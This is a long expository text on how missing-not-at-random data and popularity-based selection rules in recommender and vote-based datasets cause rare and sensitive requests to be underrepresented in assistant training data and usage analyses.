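Most people rate only a small part of what they hear or watch, and they do not pick that part at random. Statisticians distinguish between data that are missing at random and data that are missing not at random. Let X be the full set of ratings, most of which nobody can see, and let R record which of them are visible. The data are missing at random if

P(R | X) = P(R | visible part of X)

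This condition means that, once the visible ratings are taken into account, the values of the hidden ratings don't affect which ones are hidden. A model can then usually learn from the visible ratings and ignore why the others are missing. If people tend to skip songs because they dislike them, the condition fails, and a model that ignores the skipping will overestimate how much people like the songs.

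Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, tested this with listeners to Yahoo's internet radio service. In August and September 2006, volunteers rated ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. The researchers compared these ratings with those the same people had already given to songs they chose themselves. The main analysis covered 5,400 listeners who had rated at least ten songs from the pool before the study.

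Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer for the random songs. Most of the gap came from which songs people had rated, rather than from harsher ratings in the survey. In about 1,700 cases a listener had rated the same song both times, and those ratings agreed well. About 65% of listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Nearly 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about, so mild opinions were the most likely to be missing. Listeners could also steer the station towards music they liked, so they heard fewer songs they would have disliked.

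Suppose a listener would love 20 of 100 songs and feel neutral about the other 80. If she rates 90% of the songs she loves and 40% of the rest, her ratings will cover 18 loved songs and 32 neutral ones. A system that treats these ratings as representative would estimate that she loves 36% of songs, when the true share is 20%.

The usual test would not reveal the mistake. Developers normally hide some of the ratings, train on the others and check how well the system predicts the hidden ones. But the hidden ratings are also for songs that people chose to rate, and 36% of those really are loved songs. Marlin and colleagues point out that the error measured this way can be an arbitrarily poor guide to the error on all songs, so they trained their models on songs that people had chosen and tested them on songs assigned at random.

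### Correcting for what people choose to rate

Recommender researchers call the chance that a rating is visible its propensity. Weighting by the inverse of the propensity is the same correction as the importance weighting described earlier. In the example, each loved song counts as 1/0.9 songs and each neutral one as 1/0.4, which brings the totals back to 20 and 80. These propensities depend on the listener's opinion of songs she has not rated, so researchers can't estimate them from the visible ratings alone without further assumptions. A random sample makes the estimate possible because it shows how common each opinion is before people choose what to rate.

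Marlin and colleagues built a model in which the chance of seeing a rating depends on the rating itself, and trained it together with a model of people's tastes. The combined model predicted ratings of randomly assigned songs significantly better than a model that treated the missing ratings as missing at random.

Other researchers have since used Yahoo's data to test their own corrections. *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018) describes a version in which nearly 98% of the possible ratings are missing, and the share of listeners who rated a given song ranges from 0.4% to 36%. Weighting by song alone would give each rating of the least-rated song more than 80 times the weight of a rating of the most-rated one, so a few unusual listeners could determine the system's predictions for an obscure song.

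A dataset of forum questions has no equivalent of Yahoo's ten random songs. To get one, the dataset's builders would have to ask a random sample of people what they had recently wanted to know, whether or not they had posted it anywhere, and rely on them to answer honestly. A random sample from a usage log comes closer than any forum can, but it also leaves out questions that people would not ask an assistant.

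### Viewers with niche tastes, and everyone else

Biased ratings affect some users more than others. In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019) studied about a million ratings of some 3,900 films by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. They called a film popular if it was among the top 20% by number of ratings, and ranked users by the share of their rated films that were popular. The fifth of users with the lowest share were the "niche" group, and more than half of the films they had rated were unpopular. The fifth with the highest share were "blockbuster-focused", and on average over 85% of the films they had rated were popular. The remaining users were "diverse".

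The researchers then had several standard algorithms recommend ten films to each user. Every algorithm except random choice recommended a larger share of popular films than users had rated, and the mismatch was greatest for the niche group. These users had also rated the most films, so a lack of data about them was not the cause. A more likely cause is that few other people had rated the films they liked, and the algorithms predict what a person will enjoy from what similar people have rated.

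A later analysis by much the same team, Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2021), in *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems*, measured how concentrated the recommendations were. In the MovieLens data, 111 films, less than 3% of the total, had received just over 20% of the ratings. Those films made up more than 64% of the recommendations from one algorithm, more than 74% from another and 100% from a third, a standard method that suggests films similar to those a user has rated. The third algorithm's recommendations were as concentrated as a list of the most popular films given to everyone.

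In the same data, neglect of the tail appears to be a problem for more than a small group with unusual tastes. In the 2019 paper, unpopular films made up at least a fifth of the ratings for more than 4,000 of the 6,040 users, and nearly everyone else had rated some. Even the users most focused on blockbusters had rated many less popular films, since there are only so many blockbusters. The 2021 paper cites an estimate by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that 30% to 40% of Amazon's book sales were of titles that an ordinary bookshop would not normally stock. If requests to assistants follow a similar pattern, most people who mainly ask common questions will sometimes ask a rare one, so poor answers to rare requests would occasionally affect most users.

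A niche viewer may enjoy a famous film, so mismatched popularity does not prove that the recommendations were bad. Kowald and Lacic (2022), in *Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering-Based Multimedia Recommender Systems*, measured how accurately four algorithms predicted people's ratings of music, films, books and anime. Each dataset had 3,000 users, split into three equal groups by their interest in popular items. The group with the least interest got the least accurate predictions in all 16 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Its average error was 3% to 20% larger than that of the group with the most interest.

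This disadvantage is consistent but rarely large. For films, it was less than a tenth of a star on a five-star scale. Part of it may not come from missing data, since unusual tastes could be harder to predict even from a perfect sample. For music and books, the algorithms did best for the middle group, not for the people who preferred popular items.

### How recommendations feed back into the data

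A recommender influences the data that will train its next version. It shows people items, they watch or buy some of them, the system records those choices, and developers retrain it with those records added. An item that the system never recommends can still gain data if people find it some other way, but it gains less.

Whether this makes popular items more dominant depends on how strongly the system favours them. Suppose one film has 60 ratings and another has 40, and people watch and rate whichever film the system recommends. If it recommends each in proportion to its ratings, the first film's expected share stays at 60%, though early luck can permanently raise or lower its actual share. If it always recommends the leader, after another 100 ratings the first film has 160 and the second still has 40, which raises the first film's share to 80%. The algorithms in the MovieLens studies were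 closer to always recommending the leader, as they gave two-thirds or more of their recommendations to films that had a fifth of the ratings.

*A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) describes a field test by Lee and Hosanagar on a North American retailer's website. The recommender increased sales of niche products, but it increased sales of popular ones even more, so niche products lost share and overall sales became less diverse.

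Few studies in this field test recommendations on real customers. Klimashevskaia and colleagues reviewed 123 papers and found that the research relies heavily on offline experiments, in which researchers run algorithms on old ratings and compute statistics without anyone using the recommendations. Most of the papers assumed that favouring popular items is harmful. The reviewers warn that abstract measures can miss what matters in a particular application, and they describe cases where popular recommendations are useful, such as giving a reasonable starting point to a new user the system has no data on.

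The criticism applies to most of the MovieLens results above, which compare the popularity of recommended films with the popularity of films the user rated earlier. No user said whether the recommendations were good. Kowald and Lacic's measure is closer to what users care about, but it also relies on ratings that people chose to give, and Marlin and colleagues showed that such ratings are unrepresentative.

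Average accuracy can also make an unpersonalised list look about as good as a personalised system. In another study of MovieLens, *Potential Factors Leading to Popularity Unfairness in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Duijvestijn and Mourabet (2023) counted how many of each system's ten recommendations were films that the user had rated but that the researchers had kept out of training. A list of the most popular films, which ignores individual tastes, got 18.6% right, and one of the personalised algorithms got 18.3%.

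### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

Prompts in a vote-based dataset resemble films in a table of ratings. A few receive most of the attention, and popularity shaped the data more than need did. But most of the recommenders in these studies use collaborative filtering, which relies only on who rated what, not on the content of the items. Such a system has no information about an unrated film, even if the film is a close remake of a famous one.

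A language model takes the text of the request as input. A question about a rare clotting disease shares most of its vocabulary and much of its medical logic with questions about common diseases, and the pretraining data may have covered the rare disease too. Leaving one prompt out of the alignment data should therefore matter far less than having no ratings for a film, so the size of the effects in recommender studies is a poor guide to what would happen in an assistant.

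How much this ability helps probably depends on why a request is rare. Mansoury and colleagues found that users who prefer unpopular films seldom prefer unpopular genres. Of the users most drawn to unpopular films, about 23% were also among those most drawn to unpopular genres, and about 25% were among those most drawn to popular ones. A rare request can likewise belong to a common category, as the question about the contraceptive pill does. Other prompts should help more with such a request than with one whose whole category is rare.

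In the same study, the unequal treatment was clear with individual films but disappeared when Mansoury and colleagues grouped users by the popularity of the genres they liked. Reporting an assistant's performance only by broad topic could hide a similar weakness.

Recommenders and assistants also fail in different ways. When a recommender has only ten places to fill, each popular film it includes takes the place of another, so a neglected film may never reach the people who would like it. An assistant doesn't choose which requests it receives. It will try to answer the patient's question even if it was trained on few similar prompts, but its answer may be worse. An assistant could also fail in a way that resembles a recommender's failure, by mistaking a rare request for a more common one and answering that instead.

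The feedback loop seen in recommender systems does not automatically arise in prompt sampling, because training a model on old forum votes does not change those votes. A loop could form if developers collected new prompts from their own usage logs. People who got poor answers about a subject might stop asking about it, and the next dataset would then contain fewer such requests. The recommender studies make this plausible but do not test it.

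Votes on answers are the closest parallel to song ratings. A reward model trained on forum votes learns from people who chose to read a discussion and vote, much as Yahoo's system learned from people who chose to rate a song. If readers with mild or uncertain opinions tend not to vote, their preferences are missing not at random. Choosing questions by popularity is more like the covariate shift described earlier.

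Marlin and colleagues' testing method applies in both cases. A test set drawn from popular forum questions has the same gaps as the training data, so a model can do well on it and still badly handle the requests missing from both. Testing on a large random sample of real requests could reveal those failures.

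## What the construction rules of vote-based datasets leave out

Several groups that built datasets from forum votes have published their selection rules, so anyone can check which rule, if any, excludes a given question. The rules determine what could enter a dataset, but they are not evidence of how a trained model behaves. Developers also often combine datasets, so a question excluded from one may be included in another.

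### A medical question on Reddit

Suppose the woman with the rare clotting disease does ask about her contraceptive pill in public, on r/AskDocs, a Reddit community for medical questions. It is one of the 18 Reddit communities in the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset, so her question passes the first filter.

Stanford's researchers picked subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where they expected posts to pose a question or instruction, readers to value answers for being helpful, and answers to have some objective basis beyond personal experience. The list includes cooking, engineering, history and law, but no subreddit mainly about mental health, relationships or abuse. A question to r/legaladvice about a restraining order against a violent partner could still be included, but a question to a survivors' forum about how other people had managed to leave would be excluded at this step,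 however many votes it got.

Reddit makes it very difficult to retrieve more than the 1,000 top-scoring posts in a subreddit. The researchers started from those 1,000 and used Reddit's search to find the 25 posts most similar to each, which gave them up to 7,500 different posts per subreddit. This added some less popular posts, but only if they resembled a very popular one. For example, a question about a rare disease is unlikely to be in the top 1,000, but it might turn up as a match for a popular question about contraception.

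The post also needs a score of at least 10, which means at least nine more upvotes than downvotes. If the question about the pill gets only two votes, it is left out. The dataset also excludes edited posts, posts marked as adult content, links to other pages, and posts by moderators or deleted users. Some of these rules probably affect sensitive questions more than others. For example, a patient might edit her post to add her latest test results, and people may mark questions about sexual health as adult content.

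Even a post that meets all these conditions contributes nothing unless two of its answers score at least 2 and the later one scores higher. Requiring the later answer to score higher corrects for the head start that earlier answers have in collecting votes, because a head start can't explain why a later answer overtook an earlier one. (One line of the documentation reverses this requirement, but the description of the data fields confirms the version given here.) The requirement also means that if the first answer to a question is the best-liked one, the dataset contains no comparison that includes it.

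No such correction applies between questions, so two equally good posts can end up on opposite sides of the threshold by luck. Gilbert's finding about ignored links suggests that this happens often. The threshold is also the same in every subreddit, although Stanford acknowledges that busier subreddits have more high-scoring posts.

The resulting dataset has 385,563 comparisons, and 25% of them come from the two subreddits for cooking and baking. r/AskScienceFiction, where people ask about fictional worlds, supplies 32,945, more than four times the 7,219 from r/AskDocs. The number of comparisons isn't proportional to the number of questions, because the researchers collected up to 50 comments per post, and 50 comments can be paired in 1,225 ways. One post with many comments can therefore supply more comparisons than hundreds of posts with few.

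Stanford warns that the dataset is not meant for reducing harm, because it was not designed to include the toxic content a model would need to learn to detect toxicity. It recommends a separate Anthropic dataset for harm reduction. Toxicity is only part of what is missing, though, since a polite answer with no offensive words could still put someone with a violent partner in danger.

### Evening out topics but not popularity

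Zhou and colleagues took more care over variety when they built *LIMA*. Votes helped select 550 of their 1,000 training prompts, with 400 from Stack Exchange and 150 from Reddit. The rest came from wikiHow articles, an existing collection of language tasks and the researchers.

Stack Exchange had 179 communities, called exchanges, each on its own subject. The researchers discarded five as niche and divided the others into 75 on science and technology and 99 on everything else. They drew 200 questions from each group by temperature sampling, a way of sampling from groups of very different sizes without letting the largest supply almost everything. In the usual formula, if exchange i has nᵢ questions, the chance that the next question comes from it is

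nᵢ^(1/τ) / Σ nⱼ^(1/τ)

where τ is the temperature and the sum runs over all the exchanges in the group. At τ = 1, each exchange's share is proportional to its size. Higher temperatures make the shares more equal.

Zhou and colleagues used τ = 3, which replaces each size with its cube root. If one exchange has a million questions and another has a thousand, the ratio between them falls from 1,000:1 to 10:1. If these were the only two exchanges, the smaller one would get an average of 0.2 out of 200 draws at τ = 1 and about 18 at τ = 3.

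This evens out the topics, but within each exchange the researchers still selected questions by popularity, taking the highest-scoring ones that met their other conditions. In the example, the dataset would contain the top 18 of the thousand questions and the top 182 of the million, and every question below those ranks would have a selection probability of zero. Raising the temperature could never give the smaller exchange more than half of the 200 draws, so its 500th question would be excluded at any setting. Changing the temperature also wouldn't add any questions from the five discarded exchanges.

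The other conditions favour questions that need little explanation. A question had to make sense from its title alone, which would be hard for a patient who needs to describe her disease, symptoms and other medicines. The top answer needed a score of at least 10, had to be between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, and could not use words such as "I" or "my". The researchers excluded these words because they wanted answers that sounded like an assistant, but the rule also excludes answers in which people describe going through the same thing themselves.

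The researchers picked the Reddit prompts by hand from among the most upvoted posts in two subreddits. The 150 in the training set are premises for stories. Another 70, from r/AskReddit, went into the 300-prompt test set, so popularity also affected which prompts the researchers used to evaluate the model.

The researchers also included 13 training prompts (1.3% of the total) with some degree of toxicity or malevolence, and wrote answers that partly or completely refuse them. These are examples of when to refuse. Someone who describes being hit by her partner needs help, and a model that had only learned to refuse when violence comes up would serve her badly.

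### A keyword filter after the vote filter

*COIG-CQIA* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chinese dataset inspired by *LIMA*. Much of it comes from encyclopedias and exams, but one large source is the question-and-answer site Zhihu. The paper gives the number of answers left after each filter.

| Filter | Answers left | Share removed by this filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | – |
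| More than 50 upvotes | 2 million | 80% |
| No sensitive or potentially harmful keywords | 100,000 | 95% |
| Score above 8 out of 10 from GPT-4 | About 8,000 | 92% |
| Human review | 5,600 | 30% |

The vote filter removed 8 million answers, and the keyword filter removed 1.9 million. But the keyword filter removed a larger fraction of the answers that reached it, all of which had already proved popular. A question about suicidal thoughts could be excluded because of a single word, even if thousands of people had found an answer to it helpful.

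It is hard to believe that 95% of the best-liked answers on a general website were harmful. The keyword list may have been very broad, and long answers have many chances to contain a listed word. If one sentence in twenty contained one, independently of the others, an answer of 58 sentences would have only about a 5% chance of passing. A keyword filter also can't distinguish advice on helping a suicidal friend from encouragement to commit suicide, because both contain the same words.

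The final number of Zhihu answers is unclear. The paper's description of the filters ends with 5,600 answers, but its table of sources lists 8,837. The larger figure is closer to the count before human review, so the table may describe that earlier stage.

Bai and colleagues restored some sensitive material from other sources. They added 906 prompts that people had written to provoke biased or discriminatory answers, with expert replies, on subjects including psychology, children's education and intimate relationships. These make up 1.9% of the 48,375 examples. They made another 17% from a medical encyclopedia, using templates to produce prompts such as a request for a professional introduction to joint pain. These prompts cover many diseases, but a person in pain is unlikely to ask in those words.

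Popularity more directly influenced the prompts from Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum known for puns and trick questions. The researchers took its 500 most upvoted threads, removed those that were toxic or could not serve as instructions, and kept 240.

### Older datasets with a low threshold or none

Some datasets built from Reddit have a lower score threshold. Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) built *ELI5* from a subreddit where people ask for explanations that a five-year-old could understand. They kept a question if it and at least one of its answers had a score of at least 2, to ensure that somebody other than the author had read the thread and found it appropriate.

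This rule left 272,000 questions from the period up to July 2018. Stanford used the same subreddit but could take at most 7,500 posts from it, less than 3% of that number. A low threshold therefore keeps many questions that few people noticed, but it still excludes those nobody voted for. It also doesn't correct for the choice of subreddit. About 45% of the questions in *ELI5* ask why something is so and 27% ask how, such as how jellyfish function without brains. Someone who has to decide tonight whether to leave home would probably ask elsewhere.

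*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early paper on training with human preferences, used a dataset with no vote threshold among its listed filters. The dataset consists of Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, labeled "TL;DR". The researchers accepted posts only from an approved list of subreddits and dropped those that were too long or whose titles began with "Edit" or "Update". They also tried to remove posts on certain topics, such as graphic sex or suicide. This left 287,790 posts, which they used for reinforcement learning. Further rules about the summaries reduced the set for supervised fine-tuning to 123,169.

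This dataset contains many posts about private problems. The subreddit r/relationships supplies 54% of the training posts, and about two-thirds of them all involve relationships in some way. r/AskDocs supplies 283 posts, or 0.24%. The posts come from 29 subreddits, but so unevenly that the effective sample size formula gives only about three subreddits. A dataset without a vote threshold can still have poor coverage if a few busy communities supply most of the posts.

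Posts on sensitive subjects can evidently enter a dataset in large numbers when its builders include the communities that discuss them, even though the topic filter removed one of the most serious subjects. But the model's task was to summarise the posts, and learning to summarise an account of a violent relationship is different from learning how to respond to the person who wrote it.

### Whether stigmatised questions fail more often

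On Reddit, people with embarrassing or stigmatised questions sometimes post from a throwaway account, created for one purpose and then abandoned. In *Identity Management and Mental Health Discourse in Social Media*, Pavalanathan and De Choudhury (2015) looked for these accounts in posts from late 2013 and early 2014 by searching for usernames that included "throwaway" or something similar. Throwaway accounts had written 7.85% of the posts in mental-health subreddits and 1.37% of those in a comparison group.

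Throwaway posts about mental health also received an average of only 6 more upvotes than downvotes, compared with 43 for throwaway posts in the other subreddits. (The paper defines this measure as a fraction of all votes, but figures above 1 make sense only as plain differences.) An average of 6 is below the 9 that the Stanford rule requires. But much of the gap may come from audience size, because the comparison group included huge subreddits such as r/AskReddit and r/funny. The comparison group also contained only 299 throwaway posts.

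A comparison within the same communities avoids most of that problem. In *Mental Health Discourse on reddit*, De Choudhury and De studied eight mental-health subreddits over seven weeks in 2013. Posts received an average of 8.4 upvotes and 1.3 downvotes, again too few to reach the Stanford threshold. A few high-scoring posts probably raised that average, so the typical post would have scored lower. However, they collected the posts in daily rounds and may have missed some later votes.

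Within these subreddits, posts from throwaway accounts had lower scores than other posts but more comments. Posts with more negative words also tended to receive fewer net votes and slightly more comments. Readers apparently respond to a distressed post by commenting, and may be reluctant to "like" it. If dataset builders chose questions by number of comments instead of score, they might include more of these posts.

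Few of the comments would pass *LIMA*'s rules for Stack Exchange answers. De Choudhury and De classed 36% of the supportive comments as emotional support and 13% as information. One of their examples wishes the poster luck and adds that the commenter is "in the same boat my friend". It is too short for *LIMA*, and the word "my" would also disqualify it.

Throwaway accounts are an imperfect sign of a sensitive question, partly because a search by name misses many of them. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (Reagle, 2023) cites an earlier study in which only 41% of posts whose writers said they were using a throwaway came from an account with "throwaway" in its name. The link with mental health may also be weaker than it seems. In *Posting patterns in peer online support forums and their associations with emotions*, a study of Reddit users with bipolar disorder, accounts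 with fewer than eight posts were as likely to post only outside mental-health subreddits as only inside them. Some of those accounts may have belonged to people who rarely post.

Moderators are another possible obstacle. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (Guo and Caine, 2025) examined moderation records from 340 subreddits that had agreed to publish them. The odds that moderators would remove a post or comment were 71.5% higher if it came from a throwaway account. But the records contained only 106 entries for throwaway accounts, of which 48 were removals. Guo and Caine read all 48 removed posts and comments and judged that every one had broken a rule. Their published example is an advertisement for pornography, so these removals are poor evidence that moderators delete sincere questions.

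The same study found fewer removals in more sensitive subreddits. Two assistants rated each subreddit's sensitivity from 1 to 5, and the odds of removal fell by 26.5% with each extra point. Other differences between the subreddits, such as how strict their rules are, may explain part of this. Still, the finding counts against the idea that moderators are the main reason sensitive questions go missing.

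Reddit users delete many of their own posts. In August 2022, Reagle looked up the first 1,000 posts made from 1 March of that year in a set of subreddits and counted how many were gone. The last column below is a rough estimate of how many posts neither users nor moderators removed, assuming the two act independently.

| Subreddits | Deleted by the author | Removed by moderators | Estimated survival |
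|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 20% | 38% | 50% |
| Mental health, addiction and autism | 32% | 16% | 57% |
| r/Advice | 47% | 43% | 30% |
| r/relationship_advice | 54% | 48% | 24% |
| r/AmItheAsshole (users ask if they were in the wrong) | 43% | 78% | 12% |

Users delete mental-health posts more often than technology posts, but moderators remove fewer of them, so the two kinds survive at about the same rate. Requests for personal advice survive much less often. If dataset builders treated all surviving posts equally, a post on r/relationship_advice would be about half as likely to be selected as one about technology. These estimates assume that deletion and removal are independent, but some people may delete a post because moderators have already removed it, in which case the actual survival rates would be higher.

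Deleting a Reddit post also triggers one of the Stanford rules, because the author's name disappears along with the text and the post looks as if it came from a deleted user. Most deletions happen within a day or a week, long before a dataset builder searches for the top posts of all time.

When a post on r/relationship_advice becomes too popular, a program copies its text into a comment and deletes the original to protect the author from too much attention. Someone who collected the subreddit's highest-scoring posts would find many of them blank.

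None of these studies applied a dataset's full set of rules to a sample of posts, so they can't show exactly how much more often the rules exclude stigmatised questions. The evidence is clearest for the choice of subreddits and for keyword filters, which exclude some sensitive subjects by design. It is weaker for vote thresholds, where the effect of audience size is hard to separate from that of stigma, and mixed for deletion and moderation.

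Dataset builders could recover some deleted posts from archives such as Pushshift, which copies Reddit posts soon after they appear. Most of the 30 people Reagle interviewed were not very worried about such copies, as long as nobody could easily connect the copies to their identity. But some had deleted posts to hide them from people who might look at their Reddit profile, and few would have expected to find their words in a training set. Recovering the posts would improve coverage, but it would mean using questions that their authors had chosen to withdraw.

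## How dataset contents compare with what people ask

Researchers sort a dataset's prompts to find out which kinds of question it contains and in what proportions, then compare those proportions with a record of what people ask. The available records of real use have also been filtered, which limits what the comparison can reveal.

### How a coverage analysis works

One way to sort prompts is to write a list of categories and have a language model label each prompt. *CDT* (Mo, Ma and colleagues, 2025) labels each instruction by the thinking skill it needs, its subject and the type of task. It lists 18 skills, 33 subjects and 16 tasks, or 9,504 possible combinations. Its coverage score is the share of these combinations that a dataset contains. This differs from coverage of real requests, because nobody may ask for some of the combinations.

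Another way is to derive the categories from the prompts. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means clustering algorithm then places a chosen number of centres among these lists. It assigns each prompt to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats these two steps until little changes.

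Anthropic uses a system called Clio to study how people use its assistant Claude (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation, and the system clusters the summaries. A model then names the clusters and groups them into broader ones. For example, one user asked why their crew in a Roblox game would want to play ranked matches while the top crews were online. Clio filed this under competitive gaming strategies, then under gaming and sports business, and finally under media content and entertainment, a category from which an analyst would learn almost nothing about the question.

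Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, use a grid instead of named categories. They project the embeddings onto a plane, divide it into a 500 by 500 grid, and count the squares that contain more than one prompt.

Coverage ignores how many prompts each category has, so researchers also measure balance. Mo and colleagues use Shannon entropy, which is

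H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

when measured in bits, where pᵢ is the share of prompts in category i. It is highest when all categories are equally common. If the categories are squares on a map of embeddings, the same formula gives spatial entropy, which is high when prompts are spread evenly across the map.

These measures are somewhat related to performance. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on each of 36 subsets of a large collection. Coverage, together with an estimate of how much a model could learn from the examples, explained over 70% of the variation in the models' error. But the researchers averaged the error over prompts from the same collection, so any kind of request missing from the whole collection could not have affected the result.

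### A high score with a category missing

A dataset can score well on coverage and balance yet contain nothing on an important subject. The figures in this table are invented.

| Kind of request | Share of real requests | Share of dataset | Dataset share ÷ real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and explanations | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Writing | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Everyday advice | 28% | 20% | 0.71 |
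| Programming | 6% | 20% | 3.3 |
| Mathematics | 4% | 20% | 5 |
| Abuse or suicide | 2% | 0% | 0 |
| **Balance (maximum 2.58 bits)** | **2.10 bits** | **2.32 bits** | – |

The dataset has no requests about abuse or suicide, yet its balance score is higher than that of real use, and therefore higher than a large random sample's would be. It covers five of the six categories, or 83%. Splitting each of those five into 20 narrower types, all present in the dataset, while leaving the missing category whole would raise coverage to 99%.

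Comparing the dataset with real use helps, but a single summary number can still hide the gap. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and 1 bit when they do not overlap at all. For real shares P, dataset shares Q and their average M, it is

JS = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

In the table this comes to 0.10 bits. A category missing from the dataset adds only half its real share to the total, so abuse and suicide account for 0.01 bits. Most of the rest comes from the surplus of programming and mathematics.

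The last column is more useful, and a zero in it is easy to see. In the earlier sampling-theory notation, it is q(x)/p(x) = s(x)/Z, which measures how easily a type of request gets into the dataset compared with the average request.

Kucia and Gawlik (2026, *Beyond Benchmark Scores*) found a real example while testing a student chatbot at Warsaw University of Technology. They used a Google tool to write 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. They also asked students what they had recently needed to know about their studies, and collected 322 different questions from 89 people. The generated questions were spread more evenly across categories but covered only 17 of the 18 in the students' questions. They left out the academic calendar, which made up 7.5% of what students asked. By the half-share rule, this missing category accounts for less than a fifth of the total divergence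 of 0.203 bits.

Generating more questions would hardly have helped, because a random sample of 165 already covered 93% of the 17 categories. The survey could also capture questions that students had never posted anywhere, though students may still have withheld embarrassing ones.

### Where the reference conversations come from

For general-purpose assistants, researchers use collections of conversations as the reference, and each collection has its own selection probability, r(x). Dividing a dataset's shares by the reference's shares therefore gives a number proportional to s(x)/r(x) instead of s(x). If people with violent partners are a tenth as likely as everyone else to appear in both the dataset and the reference, the two factors of one tenth cancel and the dataset seems to represent them normally.

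*WildChat* is probably the best public dataset of real use, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). WildChat's builders offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the conversations. The first million conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. The service was on Hugging Face, a site where people share machine-learning models, so its users were probably more technical than average. Heavy users also make up a larger share of WildChat than of a random sample of Bing Copilot logs.

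WildChat may underrepresent sensitive uses, because people who read the notice about publication could decide to ask about subjects such as their marriage elsewhere. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) raise this concern in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, although WildChat predicted the failure rates of newer models better than they had expected. In their sample of about 100,000 conversations, roughly 67% had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

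A larger version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in the later traffic from prompts with identical templates for tasks such as translation. These prompts appear to come from programs, so the paper uses only conversations from before September 2024.

*ShareGPT* consists of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to post online. Users had to think a conversation was worth sharing and be willing to share it, so the dullest and most private ones are likely to be missing, as they are from forums.

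Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two models and vote for one. Some visitors come to test the models rather than to get an answer they need. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from the group that started Chatbot Arena. They found many prompts that tested the models' limits, including a large cluster titled "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". The number of sexual prompts in such data would be a poor guide to how many people want advice on a sexual problem.

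Studies of company logs don't need volunteers. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer product. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80%. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

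People ask different assistants for different things. Tamkin and colleagues found that web and mobile application development alone made up more than 10% of a million Claude conversations from one week in October 2024. A dataset with 10% programming prompts would therefore overrepresent programming relative to ChatGPT use and underrepresent it relative to Claude use.

Two analyses of the same collection can also disagree. Willison (2024) reports that Washington Post reporters classed 7% of a random sample of 458 WildChat queries as coding. Clio put the share of coding at 15% to 25% in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The gap may come from different definitions of coding, or from labelling single queries in one analysis and whole conversations in the other. Small differences between a dataset and a reference therefore mean little unless both were classified by the same method.

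### How privacy rules hide part of the tail

Companies leave some users and conversations out of their analyses. OpenAI regularly updates its usage figures, and its *Download data and methodology* lists the exclusions for the period up to December 2025. The sample omits people who opted out of having their messages used for training, people who gave an age under 18, deleted conversations, and banned or deactivated accounts. Someone whose partner checks her phone has a reason to delete a conversation about him, and a teenager asking about abuse at home would be missing unless they had given a false age.

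The latest figures, in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), run to September 2026. OpenAI warns that they probably understate technical use because they leave out business accounts and its programming tool Codex. Comparing a dataset with these figures would therefore exaggerate how much the dataset over-represents programming.

OpenAI also adds random noise to its published statistics so that nobody can use them to learn about an individual. An error of 20 messages hardly changes a count of 20,000, but it can make a count of 30 meaningless. OpenAI's classifiers assign labels from a list fixed in advance, so they can count only the categories on that list.

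Clio doesn't need a fixed list, but it discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example. A threshold of 50 is only 0.005% of a million conversations, but it can hide a much larger share of a small sample. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes a similar system that used a threshold of 50 with 2,000 records, or 2.5%. In the invented table, 2% of real requests concern abuse or suicide. That would be about 40 of 2,000 records, so a cluster of them would probably get no summary.

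Rare requests can also disappear without falling below a threshold. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so a question about a rare clotting disease and a contraceptive pill might go into a large cluster of general medical advice. Even if such questions formed their own cluster, Clio might not keep a summary that named the disease, because its privacy rules cover anything that could identify a small number of people, and some diseases have very few patients.

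Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations and found that it recovered their true categories with 94% accuracy. The 20 categories averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each, so the test did not measure how well Clio recovers a category with only a few conversations.

These exclusions make r(x) smaller for many requests people are reluctant to post on a forum. Comparisons with company data therefore tend to understate how many sensitive requests a dataset is missing.

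### What the comparisons found

*The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early study, compared ShareGPT conversations with the tasks in standard research benchmarks rather than with training data. Users often asked for help with design and planning, which the benchmarks largely neglected or treated differently. People may have been especially likely to share a successful design or travel plan, so the conversations could overstate how common these requests were.

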